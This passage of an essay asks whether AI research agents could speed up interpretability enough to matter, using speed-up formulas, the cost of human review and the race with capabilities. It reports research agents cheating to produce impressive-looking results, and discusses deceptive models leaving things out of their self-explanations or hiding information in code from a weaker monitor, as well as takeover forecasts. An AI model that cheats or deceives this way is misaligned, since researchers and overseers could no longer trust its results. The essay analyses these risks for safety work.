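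Even a low rate of cheating can mislead researchers who look only at the best results. Suppose agents run 1,000 experiments, 20 honest ones produce an impressive result, and every cheat looks impressive. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate there would be eight cheats, or 29 per cent of the impressive results. At Gemini 4 Neon's rate there would be 80, or 80 per cent. This example is close to the worst case. Chen and colleagues' agents gained much less from cheating, perhaps because their benchmarks and monitor made it difficult.

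Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets. To test an agent's explanation of a neuron, researchers could choose new texts and interventions after the agent submits its work, and not let it revise its answer after seeing the score.

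## Whether research agents would speed up understanding enough to matter

Honest agents with good tests would still have to speed up the right work, and do it in time. The argument that they could open the black box has five premises:

1. Interpretability experiments are cheap, and agents can run many of them at once.
2. Agents can do most of the work of understanding a network.
3. Someone can check the results faster than agents produce them.
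4. Findings about parts accumulate into an account of the whole network.
5. All of this happens before models become too capable for the account to help.

### Cheap experiments

In his essay, Cammarata argues for running "experiments at agentic scale" to test explanations of a network's neurons and circuits. He wants researchers to treat each neuron or circuit according to its depth and role. This would be far too slow by hand, but agents could make it practical.

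Many agents can also share results more easily if they study the network's own neurons, because a given neuron in layer 28 is the same for all of them. The features of a sparse autoencoder can change whenever someone trains a new autoencoder, so earlier findings may no longer apply.

Extra agents help only if the work can be divided. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, explains on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour maths problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system can be a truly long task, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

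Describing neurons resembles the maths problems, while explaining how thousands of neurons combine is more like debugging. If an explanation takes 200 experiments of ten minutes each, and each experiment depends on the one before, a thousand agents will need the same 33 hours as one. The first premise is therefore well supported for the parts of a network, but less so for the whole.

### The share of the work that agents do

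If agents do a share p of the work, and do it s times as fast as people, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This formula is called Amdahl's law in computing. 1 − p is the time people still spend on their share of the work, and p/s is the time agents spend on theirs, both as fractions of the original time.

Suppose a project takes a person 40 hours, and agents can do 80 per cent of it 20 times as fast. The agents finish their 32 hours of work in 1.6 hours, but the person still needs 8 hours for the rest. The project takes 9.6 hours, a speed-up of about 4.2 times. If the agents can do 95 per cent, they take 1.9 hours and the person takes 2, a speed-up of about 10.3 times.

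| Share done by agents (p) | s = 5 | s = 20 | Infinitely fast agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 20 |

If agents did 80 per cent of the work, making them infinitely fast would raise the speed-up only from 4.2 times to 5 times. Having them do 95 per cent of the work would more than double the speed-up.

A value of 20 for s is probably high for a single agent, since METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully. But agents working in parallel could reach 20 on work that divides easily.

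METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that measured the overall speed-up directly. Researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a finetuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The speed-up over working without AI is presumably larger, since the comparison is with an older AI model. But a script's running time is much easier to measure than the quality of an explanation of how a neural network works.

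How much of the work agents can do is less certain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

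The results were worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". The update contains few judgement tasks, so it is hard to say how quickly this weakness will disappear.

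The hardest part of interpretability is deciding what would count as evidence that a model is deceptive, and designing an evaluation is a similar task. Agents might therefore do 95 per cent of the work of describing neurons but much less of the work of investigating a model's honesty.

Ordinary research at AI companies also seems harder for agents than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that their models complete 80 per cent of the time. Faisal reports the estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart at the same success rate are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If agents are reliable only on short pieces of real work, a person has to divide up each project and combine the results, which lowers p.

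Unreliable agents can still be useful if it is easy to tell which of their attempts succeeded. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time has an 87.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

### Why human review sets the limit

The formula so far assumes that nobody needs to check the agents' work. If review takes a fraction r of the project's original time, then

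speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s + r)

The human reviewers in the MechEvalAgent study took an average of 2.2 hours per project. If agents do 95 per cent of the 40-hour project, adding this review time reduces the speed-up from 10.3 to about 6.6. Extra agents can work on other projects, but each project still takes 4.2 hours of human time, 2 for the person's share of the work and 2.2 for review. One person can therefore complete at most 9.5 projects in a 40-hour week, however many agents there are. Tan's observation that review is now the bottleneck follows from this.

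When there are many simple results, people can check a random sample. Reading descriptions of all 884,736 poles in Qwen3-8B at one a minute would take more than seven working years. Checking 300 would take five hours, and if none were wrong, a researcher could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the descriptions were wrong. That is good evidence about average quality, but there could still be more than 8,000 errors. If only a few poles are involved in a dangerous behaviour, the sample will almost certainly miss them.

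Automated review could reduce the human work much further, provided people know how often the reviewer is wrong. Suppose agents write 10,000 explanations, of which 500 are wrong, and an automated reviewer catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones but also flags 5 per cent of the good ones. It flags 400 bad explanations and 475 good ones, so people have to read 875 instead of 10,000. Of the 9,125 it accepts, 100 are wrong, which is an error rate of 1.1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent before review.

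To measure the 80 per cent, researchers could plant false explanations among the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches. They would then only have to test the reviewer on a limited number of cases, not check every result. The planted errors would have to resemble the agents' real mistakes, which is difficult if people don't notice some kinds of mistake.

The reviewer would also need to run its own experiments instead of relying on the agents' reports. If it is a version of the same model as the agents, it may miss the same errors they do, and testing it on errors planted by people might not reveal this.

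Some claims can't be checked quickly. A reviewer can check that a neuron fires on future lengths of time by writing a few sentences and running them through the network, but checking that nothing in a network detects safety tests requires repeating much of the search. The third premise therefore holds best for specific, positive claims and worst for negative ones like the second example, which is the assurance a safety team would most like to have.

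### Whether the findings add up

A catalogue of correct explanations could still fail to explain the network, as Potts and others have objected. Agents could lengthen the catalogue without making it easier to use.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei writes that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers had found only a few circuits by hand, and he expected there to be millions. His estimates rely partly on the older view that networks mix concepts together, which Cammarata disputes. But the inneratom-ai measurements suggest that larger models contain more to explain, even when a smaller share of their neurons matters on each token.

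A description of a million circuits would be nearly as hard to use as the original weights unless agents could find general patterns in it. Finding those patterns would take judgement, and the work would be hard to divide among agents because recognising a pattern means comparing their findings.

The catalogue also goes out of date when a company trains a new model from scratch, because that model has new neurons. Finetuning mostly reuses existing neurons, so many labels still apply afterward. Agents could describe a new model's neurons at modest cost, but people would have to learn its larger mechanisms again unless they were similar to the old model's. General findings, such as how neurons acquire related meanings during training, are more likely to carry over than individual labels.

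### The race with capabilities

In his 2025 essay, Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence." He hoped interpretability would become an "MRI for AI" that reliably diagnoses problems in even very advanced models, and he bet strongly that this would happen within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If the bet and the early date were both right, interpretability would reach that point at least three years after those systems arrived.

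His forecast for interpretability is still unresolved in December 2026. Anthropic also had a nearer goal, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and has little time left to meet it. Researchers have used neurons to find faults planted in models, but finding most natural faults in a leading model is much harder. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, but Cammarata's results are a reason to be more optimistic about such reverse-engineering than the field was a year ago.

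Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit, access to internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

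Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even so, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly double the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

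Agents may more than double the speed of research work itself, but Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that progress also depends on computing power and data, which AI assistance does not directly increase. As a rough estimate from the speed-up formula, if research work took 60 per cent of the time and waiting for computers took the rest, agents would have to do all the research work six times as fast to double the overall pace.

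Whether faster interpretability helps therefore depends on how much faster capabilities advance too. Suppose that, at the old pace, a reliable scan was ten years away and dangerously capable models were four years away. If agents double the pace of both, the models arrive in two years and the scan in five. To arrive first, interpretability has to speed up by more than 10/4, or 2.5, times as much as capabilities:

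| Speed-up in capabilities | Speed-up interpretability must exceed | Share of interpretability work agents must do, if s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.25 | 73% |
| 2 | 5 | 84% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 91% |

The ten-year and four-year figures are invented, and the shares in the table don't include review time. If review takes as long as in the 40-hour example, the last share rises from 91 to 97 per cent.

Agents that save labour could speed up interpretability more than capabilities research, because many interpretability experiments need only a finished model and a little computing time, while capabilities researchers often have to wait for expensive training runs. But capabilities researchers can usually check whether a change worked by looking at benchmark scores, so agents may be able to do a larger share of their work.

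Forecasters disagree widely about how much time is left. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that he wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Naam thinks influential forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. If Naam is right, slow progress in agents' judgement would leave more time, but it would also make agents less useful for interpretability.

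The fifth premise is the weakest, since nothing in the evidence suggests that interpretability is speeding up 2.5 times as much as capabilities. But companies can influence the race by assigning more agents and computing power to interpretability. Amodei also argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He thinks partial progress would help too, because each advance makes it easier to diagnose some problems. Having a partial account before those systems are built could therefore be more useful than getting a complete one afterward.

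### Whose understanding counts

Agents might finish in time but produce an explanation a million pages long. Even if it predicted the network's behaviour on every test, no person could read it all. Whether the network would still be a black box depends on what people could do with the explanation.

Mathematicians can trust a proof that is too long to read if a computer has checked each step, because the checking program is short enough for people to understand. Explanations of neural networks have no equivalent checker. Experiments can test an explanation's predictions one at a time, but they can't show that the explanation is complete.

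In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice when the model is wrong, without requiring the expert to know how neural networks work. In one of his examples, a doctor asks why a model made a diagnosis and learns that it linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common at the patient's age. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a group in which the assumption doesn't hold. An agent then finds the part of the model responsible, compares ways of changing it, makes a permanent correction and checks for side effects.

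By this standard, the million-page explanation could be useful even if nobody read most of it, because an agent could pick out the relevant part and express it in medical terms. Barez warns that a system trained only to make accurate predictions might give explanations that sound correct without helping experts catch mistakes. His paper is a research agenda, however, and does not yet show that doctors would catch more errors with an agent's explanations.

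Another of Barez's examples shows how explanations can give experts' mistakes, as well as their knowledge, more influence over a model. A patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The explanation shows that the model gave little weight to the flight, which Barez treats as a reason to consider jet lag instead. But breathlessness after a long flight can also be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs. A doctor who missed this and permanently steered the model towards jet lag could make it more dangerous.

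Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried to expand what experts know. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Kim had chess grandmasters learn concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing system, by solving puzzles based on board positions. The approach draws on the "zone of proximal development", a teaching term for what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. The players got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, though it is hard to tell how complete their understanding was.

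This is encouraging because the network's knowledge was within reach of human experts. But the learners were among the best chess players in the world, and chess has puzzles with clear answers. Science has no obvious equivalent to these puzzles, and researchers also need to explain their methods to one another. Writing puzzles that teach someone how a model deceives people would be even harder, because the teacher would first need to know which of the model's answers were deceptive.

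Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, worries that computers will soon produce solutions that no physicist can understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America, but thinks other tools, perhaps including AI, could break the solutions into manageable pieces. For safety work, people would also have to trust the system that chose the pieces, because a deceptive model asked to explain itself could leave out something important.

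One proposal is to have a weaker model interpret a stronger one. People have better reason to trust the weaker model, because it might be too limited to carry out a complicated deception or they might have tested it more thoroughly. It could still learn about the stronger model by experiment, much as a biologist can study an eagle's vision without seeing as well as an eagle.

The weaker model might lack the concepts it needs, though. Suppose the stronger model had found a new way to hide information in computer code. The weaker one might describe the neurons involved as responding to "unusual formatting", which would be accurate but would miss the danger. The stronger model could instead propose explanations for the weaker one to test with interventions. This would catch false explanations more easily than omissions, because the weaker model can test only mechanisms that either model has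 proposed.
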